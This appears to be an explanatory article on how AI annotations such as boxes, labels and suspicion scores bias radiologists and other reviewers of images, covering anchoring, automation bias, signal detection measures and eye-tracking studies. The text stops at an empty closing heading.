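# How machine-generated annotations bias the people who review images, video and other media

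## What are anchoring and automation bias, and how are they measured?

Software now often processes images, video and sound recordings before people review them. A radiologist opens a chest X-ray and finds a box around a shadow, a content moderator opens a clip that already has a score for violence, and a transcriber starts from a machine's draft. The software can save time and catch things the reviewer would have missed, but when it is wrong, the reviewer may make a mistake they would not have made alone. Psychologists first described this effect in aviation, and much of the evidence on images now comes from medicine.

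A radiologist might examine a mammogram with a faint dense patch that could be a small tumour or overlapping layers of normal tissue. Working alone, she would correctly lean towards "normal", but the software has labelled the image "abnormal", and she calls the patient back for more tests. The wrong label may have distorted what she saw, or she may have seen what she would have seen without it and taken the advice of a system with a good record. Her decision is the same either way, so it can't show which happened, and this causes most of the difficulty in measuring a machine's influence on reviewers.

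A *machine annotation* is anything that a system attaches to the *source* (the image, video or recording) before a person judges it. It may be a mark (such as a box or an arrow), a label, a caption, a transcript, a draft report or a numerical score. Annotations differ in how much they leave the person to decide, from a box that marks a place without interpreting it to a draft report that states a conclusion.

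Annotations also differ in when they appear. In *concurrent display*, source and annotation appear together from the start. In *source-first display*, the reviewer records a judgement of the source before the annotation appears. In *on-request display*, the annotation appears only when the reviewer asks for it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine close to source-first display in MASAI, a large randomized trial of mammography screening. Readers first went through each examination without the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD, software that marks suspicious places on a medical image), and then again with them.

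### Anchoring, automation bias and the opposite fault

Anchoring is the tendency of a value or interpretation seen early to pull later judgements towards it. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the value in front of them and stop adjusting it too soon.

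People can also generate the starting value themselves. In the same article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw it written as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw it written in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. A reviewer's own first glance at an image could in principle anchor her in the same way.

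Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including what they can see for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka and colleagues, as *Black Box Warning* recounts, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have.

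Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. A *commission error* means accepting a wrong machine annotation, as when the radiologist above acts on the false "abnormal". An *omission error* means failing to notice something because the machine did not mark it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a small study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without help and 39% with the software switched on. The software had left those images blank, and the readers apparently took the lack of marks as evidence that there was no cancer. Accepting a wrong label of "normal" has features of both errors, since the reader accepts a false annotation and misses something as a result. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias may be strongest in this case. It also distinguishes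 the bias from *automation complacency*, in which users check a system's output less carefully when it has generally been reliable and they are busy or near the end of a shift.

Anchoring and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. Conti and colleagues illustrate anchoring with a radiologist who notices subtle spiculations (fine spikes at the edge of a lesion) but drops her concern because she trusts the software's low malignancy score. Their example of automation bias is a radiologist who sees no marks from the software on an image and signs it off without a close look. Both radiologists rely on trust in the software, whereas wheel-of-fortune anchoring occurs even though people don't believe the wheel provides any information about the United Nations. These effects also may not be specific to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, incorrect advice reduced physicians'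 accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and ignore good advice, which economists call *automation neglect*. The same reviewer may make both errors, following the machine's bad advice on one image and overruling its good advice on the next, and an average over many images can hide this.

### When agreement with the machine is the right answer

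Agreement with a machine is not in itself a bias, and Bayes' theorem shows why. Write the reviewer's own opinion as odds. The radiologist thinks the mammogram three times as likely to be normal as abnormal, so her odds are 3:1 for "normal". Then write the strength of the label as a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often the system attaches "abnormal" to abnormal images than to normal ones. A system that attaches it to 90% of abnormal images and 10% of normal ones has a likelihood ratio of 9:1. If the label is independent of her reading, given what is truly in the image, she should multiply the two:

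final odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1:3 for "abnormal" times 9 give 3:1 for "abnormal". She should follow the label against her own impression, and that remains the right decision even if the patient later turns out to be healthy. Now suppose the system is much weaker and attaches "abnormal" to 60% of abnormal images and 40% of normal ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5:1, and the same sum gives 2:1 for "normal". She should overrule it. Her eyes and the image are the same in both cases, and only the system's record differs. (In medicine the threshold for action is rarely even odds, either. A missed cancer costs more than a needless recall, so a radiologist may be right to recall a patient who is probably healthy.)

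All this assumes that the label has not influenced her reading of 3:1. In concurrent display she sees the label while she is forming her impression, and it may make the faint patch look more suspicious. Suppose the system's "abnormal" label has a likelihood ratio of 2:1. Combining it once with her uninfluenced reading of 3:1 for "normal" gives 3:2 for "normal". But if the label has already influenced her, she takes the 3:2 to be her own opinion. She then treats the label as new evidence, multiplies by 2 again, and arrives at 4:3 for "abnormal". She has counted one label twice and reversed a correct decision, while feeling that her own judgement agreed with the machine's output. The obvious remedy is source-first display, which has her settle on a reading before she sees the label.

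A second route to double counting survives source-first display. Reviewer and machine look at the same pixels, and they may respond to the same misleading shadow. The machine's "abnormal" then adds little to what the reviewer already knows, even if she formed her view in complete isolation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, built both the weighting and the overlap into one formula, which in words runs:

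log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the machine's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

A radiologist who follows Bayes exactly has b = d = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen on the film. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d and automation neglect as b smaller than d. If the radiologist uses a likelihood ratio that treats the machine's prediction as unrelated to her own reading, they call this *signal dependence neglect*.

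They then fitted the formula to an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The software's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participants, judged against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the software's predictions, but their average diagnostic quality did not improve. It rose where the software was highly confident and fell where the software was uncertain. The version of the formula that best described the data combined automation neglect (giving the machine too little weight) with signal dependence neglect (treating evidence shared with the machine as if it were new). According to Agarwal and colleagues' theory, automation neglect alone would have left the radiologists better off with the software than without it. Only signal dependence neglect can make a reader worse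 off, for certain combinations of the reader's and the software's opinions.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. Participants still gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of a machine's advice as the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for the way the person misuses it. For a perfect Bayesian the penalty is zero, so extra information never hurts on average. For a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent, the result depends on how much of the machine's information is redundant. With little overlap, even an imperfect person benefits. With moderate overlap, advice from a strong machine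 helps, but advice from a weak one makes the person's decisions worse. With heavy overlap, showing the person the advice is never the best option, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. These results are theoretical, and a hospital would need an estimate of the overlap for a given imaging task before using them.

### A hundred images with twenty wrong labels

Suppose a system labels 100 images as normal or abnormal and gets 20 wrong. One group of reviewers sees only the images, and a second, equally skilled group also sees the labels. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

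| | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80 images with a correct label | 64 | 74 |
| 20 images with a wrong label | 15 | 8 |
| All 100 images | 79 | 82 |

With the machine's labels, the reviewers' total rises from 79 to 82, above the machine's own score of 80. But their score on the wrongly labelled images drops from 15 to 8. This is over-reliance, meaning that the aided reviewers followed the machine where they would have done better not to. The total still rises because they gained ten images among the correctly labelled ones, more than the seven they lost. The table also shows the opposite fault, since aided reviewers still got six images wrong despite seeing a correct label.

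Any study that wants to attribute errors to annotations needs an unaided arm, in which reviewers judge the same images without annotations. A researcher who had only aided reviewers would see 12 errors on the 20 wrongly labelled images and might attribute all of them to the labels, but five would have happened anyway because some images are hard. Agreement rates mislead in the same way. The aided reviewers agree with the machine on 86 images, 74 where it is right and 12 where it is wrong. That looks like heavy deference, but reviewers who never saw a label would agree with it on 69.

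*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* shows why such a control arm is useful, though its task did not involve images. Compared with a control condition with no decision support, correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. Without the control condition, there would have been no way to tell whether participants missed those errors because of the software or because the prescriptions were difficult. Sánchez concludes that researchers in medicine should measure assisted and unassisted performance directly and not infer benefit from the model's accuracy.

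The unaided arm can consist of different people or the same people on another day. Using the same people removes differences in skill, but they may remember an image or its label. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist read every case with and without the software's predictions, at least two weeks apart. They found that the radiologists' answers moved towards the software's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

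The proportion of wrong labels needs as much attention as the control. In the invented table, correct labels raise accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and wrong labels lower it by 35. If those rates held steady, the labels would reduce overall accuracy once the machine erred on more than about 26% of images. With 30 wrong labels in 100, aided reviewers would get about 77 images right and unaided reviewers 78 or 79. Experimenters often include many wrong labels so that they have enough to study (12 of 40 in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues), so an overall score from the laboratory is a poor guide to the same software's effect in a clinic. Separate scores for correctly and wrongly labelled images generalize better, although reviewers may also trust a system less after catching several of its errors.

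Another measure counts how often reviewers change their decisions after seeing the machine's advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Reviewers must record a decision before the advice appears, so this measure works only with source-first display. It must also count the wrong decisions that the advice corrected, or any influential system will look harmful.

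### Sensitivity, specificity, d′ and c

Accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as the same mistake, but medical studies usually separate them. *Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal images that the reader calls abnormal. *Specificity* is the share of normal images that the reader calls normal. Annotations often raise one and lower the other, which makes it hard to tell whether the reader has become better at spotting abnormalities or just more willing to call an image abnormal.

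Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that models decisions under noise, offers a way to separate these. It starts from the hit rate, which is the same thing as sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

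d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reader tells abnormal images from normal ones, and a d′ of 0 means the reader does no better than chance. The second, the criterion c, measures how much evidence the reader requires before saying "abnormal". A c of 0 is neutral, and a negative c means the reader leans toward saying "abnormal".

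A reader with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If annotations raise her hits to 90% and her false alarms to 34%, her d′ becomes 1.69 and her c becomes −0.43. She discriminates about as well as before but has lowered her threshold, which she could have done without any software. If her hits rose to 90% while her false alarms stayed at 20%, her d′ would rise to 2.12, a real improvement in discrimination.

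An overall c can conceal the influence of labels completely. A reader who leans towards "abnormal" whenever the label reads "abnormal", and towards "normal" whenever it reads "normal", makes two shifts that cancel out in the average. Researchers should therefore compute c separately for each label. Even then a shift is not automatically a fault, because a good reader ought to demand less evidence after a trustworthy warning. If half the images are abnormal and both kinds of error cost the same, the best criterion after an independent "abnormal" label is minus the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, divided by d′. For the reader with a d′ of 1.68 that comes to −1.3 for a label of 9:1 and only −0.24 for a label of 1.5:1. A reader who shifts by 1.3 for the weak label is giving it more than five times its due weight. (The model assumes well-behaved normal curves, and z is infinite at 0%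 and 100%, so small studies with perfect scores have to adjust them before the formulas work.)

### Anchoring or plain deference?

Researchers often use "anchoring" for any tendency to follow AI advice. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) re-examines two experiments from *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) to argue against this use of the word. Neither experiment used images, but his objection applies equally to images.

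In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts, such as study hours, absences and past failures. Rastogi and colleagues told them that an AI model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which it was that accurate, but its accuracy on the full test set was 66.5%. The workers then judged 36 cases while seeing the model's prediction. In eight of these, the experimenters had flipped a correct prediction to a wrong one. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. Workers disagreed with the flipped predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that people need time to adjust away from an anchor. The trend was statistically weak, with a slope of 0.01 per second and a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.018.

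The second experiment had 479 participants, including a group that worked without the model's help. The experimenters showed participants three useful facts that they withheld from the model, so that people had something to contribute. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, unaided participants were right 61.8% of the time, while the four aided groups were right between 36.2% and 43.8% of the time. The best of the four had extra time on low-confidence cases and saw whether the model's confidence was low or high. Over all cases, though, every group scored between 61% and 62%, and the model scored 60%. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the aided groups' lower accuracy on the model's wrong predictions to anchoring bias.

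Collins's main objection is that the first experiment can observe only disagreement with the AI. A worker who starts from the prediction and adjusts too little will often agree with it, but so will a worker who defers to it unless she sees a clear reason not to. Extra time does not distinguish the two, since it gives the first more chance to adjust and the second more chance to find a reason to disagree. Collins is also reluctant to call the workers biased for believing the AI was 85% accurate, because the experimenters had told them to expect this and they had seen practice cases that supported it.

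The model in *Deciding Fast and Slow* supports him here. It raises the perceived likelihood of the AI's output to a power β, and anchoring means a β above 1. But workers' choices reveal only the combined effect of β and the perceived likelihood. A worker who believes the AI is 85% accurate and weighs its prediction correctly (β = 1) gives the prediction a likelihood ratio of about 5.7:1. A worker who knows the AI's actual accuracy on the training data, 70.8%, but overweights the prediction with a β of about 2 will make the same choices, so counting how often each worker agrees with the AI can't show which one is anchored.

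Collins also points out that people who give an imperfect adviser any weight at all will do worse on the cases where it is wrong. For example, a reader might get 80 of 100 images right alone, and combine her impressions perfectly with an independent label that is also 80% accurate. Under the assumptions of the signal detection model, she will then get about 76 of the 80 rightly labelled images right, but only 10 of the 20 wrongly labelled ones, compared with 16 alone. She gets six fewer of the wrongly labelled images right even though she is using the labels as well as possible, and her total rises from 80 to 86. So the drop of seven in the earlier table does not show by itself that those reviewers were irrational. Their total of 82 is a better sign that they combined the evidence badly, but it does not show whether they gave the labels too much weight or too little.

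He goes further, arguing that people usually rely on algorithms too little. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues, who let people alter an algorithm's forecasts. Participants' changes made no difference on balance when they could shift each forecast by up to 10, and added error when they could instead change ten of the forecasts. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues partly fit this pattern, since they gave the software too little weight. But even if people rely too little on average, a wrong label may still lead a reviewer to disregard evidence she can see, which is the failure that matters most in reviewing.

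An experiment could separate anchoring from deference by including labels that carry no information. For some images, reviewers would watch a coin toss decide the label. Those who merely defer will ignore it, while those who anchor will still drift towards it, like the people who watched the wheel of fortune. Other images would carry real labels with truthful accuracy figures, say 60%, 75% and 90%. Deference should grow with the stated accuracy, while a pure anchoring effect should depend on it much less. Half the reviewers would see each label before the image, and half only after recording a first reading. Reviewers who weigh evidence properly should reach the same answer in either order, so a difference between the orders would point to something other than deference. Reviewers should answer on a scale, such as a probability or a size in millimetres, because yes-or-no answers conceal partial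 adjustment. The answers of people who defer will cluster at the machine's value, while those of people who anchor will be spread between that value and the answers of an unaided group.

Neither experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow* used random labels or varied the order, so neither establishes the cause. Comparing orders also has a weakness, because a recorded first reading is itself a starting value. The students who multiplied from 1 to 8 adjusted too little even though they had worked out their starting numbers themselves.

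## How do machine marks change where people look in an image?

When a reviewer misses something in an image, her answer doesn't show whether she ever looked at it. Eye trackers can help because they record where on a screen a person is looking. Researchers have used them, along with simpler experiments that record only answers and response times, to study how a box or arrow affects a search and what happens when the software leaves a target unmarked.

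### How people search an image

People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, in a patch one or two degrees wide, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. To examine a mammogram, they have to move that patch from place to place, and each pause is called a *fixation*. The eyes move three or four times a second, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Visual Search*.

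Where people look first depends partly on what stands out. They notice a red symbol among black ones almost at once, but they have to search for a letter T among Ls. A faint tumour is more like the T. A box around the tumour is more like the red symbol, so it should make people look there sooner, but a box around a harmless shadow will draw their attention just as well.

Few searchers cover the whole image. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people don't clearly remember where they have already looked, and that checking every item methodically is difficult if not impossible in most circumstances. So at some point a searcher has to stop without being certain she has seen everything. Psychologists call the point at which she gives up and answers "nothing there" her *quitting threshold*. A mark might lower this threshold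 if she thinks the marked place is the only one worth checking, and an image without marks might also lower it if the software rarely misses anything.

The searcher also has to judge what she finds. A box may lower her criterion (c in signal detection theory) for the patch inside it and raise her criterion for everything outside. This can happen even if her eye movements don't change, since she may look at a patch for several seconds and then dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

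### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an explanation by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people who seldom find anything lower their quitting threshold and stop sooner, and also demand more evidence before they report a target. Both effects have support. Rich and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to fixate the target, and several other experiments found the expected shift in the criterion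 c.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of these misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the "absent" key, and that the misses largely disappear if people can correct themselves. But Kunar notes that in later experiments people still missed more rare targets after the researchers removed such slips.

The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the images therefore contained cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic (about 30%, according to Kunar) than in the later session.

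About three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Cancers are even rarer among the images that good software leaves unmarked. Suppose that four women in 1,000 have cancer, and that the software marks 90% of the images with cancer and 10% of the others. About one unmarked image in 2,200 will then contain a cancer, compared with one image in 250 overall. It is sensible for a reader to respond to those odds by searching unmarked images less thoroughly. But she is there to catch the cancers that the software missed, and she will miss more of them if she searches this way.

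### Correct, misplaced and missing marks

Real cancers are too rare for radiologists to supply enough data in a laboratory, so psychologists often train novices instead. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) had novices search mammograms for cancers, with boxes that imitated computer-aided detection. The novices found more cancers when a box surrounded the cancer than when there were no boxes. They missed many more when the box was in the wrong place or a cancer had no box. Kunar and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance on the boxes.

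The odds may explain part of this. In a similar set-up, which Kunar later used to compare showing the boxes at different times, 100 of 1,000 images contained a cancer. The box was on the cancer in 60 of these and elsewhere in 20, and the other 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a box. An image without a box therefore had only a 3% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 10% overall, which gave participants some reason to search it less. They had less reason to do so after correctly rejecting the contents of a box, because there was still an 8% chance of a cancer elsewhere in the image, close to the overall rate.

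Eye tracking suggests that people search the rest of an image less when parts of it are marked. *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) tested 47 untrained observers in two studies. AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports that observers spent much more time on the marked areas and less time searching elsewhere. Drew told the outlet that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out, even though the simulated software was meant to be comparable to a good commercial system. Kunar summarises later work by Drew and others, which found that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare.

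Moher and colleagues tested whether the harm depends on how reliable the marks are. They had 163 participants look for a rotated T among rotated Ls, on a background textured like breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. For the other two groups, a red circle surrounded one letter in every display with a T and in half of those without. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other. Nobody told participants how accurate the circles were, but they could get some idea from 50 practice trials with feedback.

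| Share of Ts that participants found | No circles | Circle on the T 75% of the time | Circle on the T 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Circle on another letter | – | 42% | 62% |
| All displays with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |

The more accurate circles helped overall, but when they were in the wrong place, participants found only 42% of the Ts. The less accurate circles didn't cause this harm. Since the circles looked the same in both groups, their appearance alone can't explain it. Moher and colleagues attribute the harm to *early quitting*, in which people stop searching sooner than they would have without the mark.

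Some early quitting would have been reasonable here. Participants who found an L inside one of the more accurate circles had only a 20% chance of finding a T elsewhere. With the less accurate circles the chance was 43%, and without circles it was 33% at the start of every search. The group with the less accurate circles had more reason to keep looking than the group without circles, but it did no better. In an earlier experiment by Moher, people also quit sooner and missed more targets when a conspicuous object appeared that was never the target. Perhaps the less accurate circles distracted people but also gave them good reason to keep searching.

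People can also neglect the rest of an image without quitting early. Moher and colleagues describe one of Drew's experiments in which people missed more targets when a mark was on something else, and looked at less of the display when there were marks. Their response times, however, did not show the usual signs of early quitting. They may have searched for just as long but spent more of that time on the marked places.

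Expecting marks can change how people search an image before any marks appear. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) gave non-experts a task modelled on breast screening in which they searched each image first without marks and then with them. According to Kunar, people covered less of the image in that first search than they did when they expected no marks.

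### What radiologists look at

Two studies tracked radiologists' eyes with and without marks and reached different results. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without a commercial AI system. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. They told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In fact, the correct boxes came from the dataset's annotations, and a radiologist had placed the false ones on misleading structures such as overlapping ribs and nipple shadows.

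| Change with marks | Gommers and colleagues (mammograms) | Matsumoto and colleagues (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first look at the lesion | No clear change (3.4 to 3.8 seconds) | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Coverage of the breast or lungs | 11.1% to 9.5% | 10.5 percentage points higher |
| Reading time | No clear change (29.4 to 30.8 seconds) | 4.9 seconds longer |

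In both studies, radiologists looked at lesions for longer when the software was on. Gommers and colleagues also found that they looked at less of the breast, the same trade-off Drew and colleagues had seen in novices. Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, and accuracy did improve. The area under the curve, a measure of how well readers rank cancers above healthy images (1 is perfect), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. But looking at less of the breast helps only when the marks are in the right places, and averages over all the images don't show how well readers found cancers outside the marks.

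Matsumoto and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which radiologists found the lesion faster and then checked the lungs more thoroughly. The study design may explain part of this, because all three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. They may have worked faster the second time, which would make the boxes appear to increase reading time and coverage. The quicker first look at the lesion is more convincing, because practice should have favoured the session without boxes. An earlier study of bowel scans, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), likewise found that marks drew readers to polyps sooner and lengthened the reading. The two coverage figures are not directly comparable, since Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze crossed and Gommers and colleagues counted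 only the area around fixations.

The averages for the chest X-rays also hide a large difference between the three radiologists. One of them accepted about 95% of what the boxes indicated. Of the 12 X-rays with a lesion but no box, this radiologist got eight right in the session without boxes and two in the session with them. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, the number right fell from seven to two. Following the boxes still raised this radiologist's accuracy across all 180 X-rays from about 74% to 81%. The same radiologist had the shortest reading times and the lowest coverage, both with and without boxes. With boxes, the other two radiologists each did slightly better on the unmarked lesions and lost no more than two of the healthy X-rays with a false box.

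*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found that British readers' median sensitivity on cancers missed by AI software fell from 71% when they read without the software to 39% when they read with it. Ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. The system marked any region to which it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. In the rest, it correctly marked 26 cancers and correctly passed six healthy cases.

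With the software, the readers' median specificity on the 14 false alarms rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the marks, they would have recalled more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram with three false marks. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The marks' low scores (35%, 35% and 10%) may have reassured them.

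Readers therefore recalled fewer patients with the software, both when it had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. The software may have caused this, but the round with AI always came second, so readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone by then. Such a change would have to be large to explain a drop of 32 percentage points, though, and it should also have lowered the readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the software marked.

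The changes in gaze were much smaller than the changes in accuracy. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of about one fixation in a half-minute reading. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie attributes the second result to the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports it for the false alarms. Since people normally move their eyes several times a second, these counts presumably leave out most shorter pauses.

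Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, in comments quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). They add that correct software output did not change how readers fixated. Readers took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. They may have been checking each mark, but cases with many marks may also be harder to read.

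### Failure to look and failure to recognise

A radiologist can miss a cancer because she never looked at it or looked but did not recognise it. In Conti and colleagues' examples, the radiologist who signed off an unmarked image may never have seen the lesion, while the one who trusted the low score had already noticed it.

Both kinds of failure are common without any software. Radiologists miss as many as 30% of cancers, and in more than a third of these misses they never look directly at the area around the cancer, according to research summarised in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. In many of the other cases they presumably looked there and still missed it. The experiments in *Errors in visual search* suggest that such failures vary with how visible the target is. People missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look might well have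 found them. They were more likely to miss the same faint targets consistently, and drawing attention to those targets reduced the errors somewhat. A correct mark may therefore help even a reader who would have looked in the right place anyway.

To tell the two failures apart, a researcher needs to know where each missed target was and whether the reader's gaze reached it. If it did, the time she spent looking there gives some idea of whether she passed over the target or considered and rejected it, although people can look directly at something without paying attention to it.

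By this standard, the evidence on wrong marks is thin. Moher and colleagues recorded only answers and response times, and inferred from these that observers quit early. Drew and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that observers searched less outside the marks, which supports a failure to look. The British mammography study is ambiguous, because a lower rate of fixations doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancers they missed. Matsumoto and colleagues measured gaze on the lesions, which could have shown whether their three readers looked at the ones they missed, but they restricted their main analysis to the 96 X-rays with a correct box. That analysis doesn't explain why one radiologist missed so many of the lesions without a box.

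Which remedies might work depends on whether the reader never looked at the cancer or looked and dismissed it. A reader who never looked might find it by searching for longer, while one who dismissed it needs to judge it without being swayed by the software. Even incomplete searches may be hard to correct, since telling people about their own eye movements did not improve their searches in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

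## How far do wrong labels move reviewers, and does expertise protect them?

In the chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, one radiologist followed the boxes far more closely than the other two. To find out why some reviewers are easier to sway, other researchers have compared people with different experience, confidence and attitudes to AI, and varied conditions such as time pressure and pay. Experienced reviewers usually do better when the machine is wrong, but it is hard to tell whether they resist wrong labels or are just better at the task.

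### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a category from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 2 means a finding is benign. Category 3 findings are probably benign and usually lead to another scan some months later. Categories 4 and 5 indicate increasing suspicion of cancer and usually lead to a biopsy. Too high a category can therefore send a healthy woman for a biopsy, and too low a category can delay a cancer diagnosis.

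In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists categorised 50 mammograms while seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The researchers simulated the system, so they could choose which suggestions would be wrong. The interface also had a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image) that the radiologists could turn off, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

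| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also affected the most experienced ones.

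Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so these gaps don't measure the harm done by wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got half of each set right on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If they would have got only 35% right, right suggestions raised it by 45 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15. A low unaided score is plausible, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories are easy to confuse.

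If the first column of figures applies to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of those 40 right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The simulated system got 70% right. Most of the radiologists would therefore have done better on average by copying every suggestion, even though almost a third of the suggestions were wrong. When they did overrule the system, it was often right. Inexperienced radiologists overruled about a fifth of the correct suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones.

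They also had some reason to trust the system, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. After that, someone with no prior opinion of the system might reasonably expect the next suggestion to be correct about 92% of the time (by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record). The suggestions for the remaining images were correct 70% of the time. Every participant saw the same good start, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

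### Resistance or skill?

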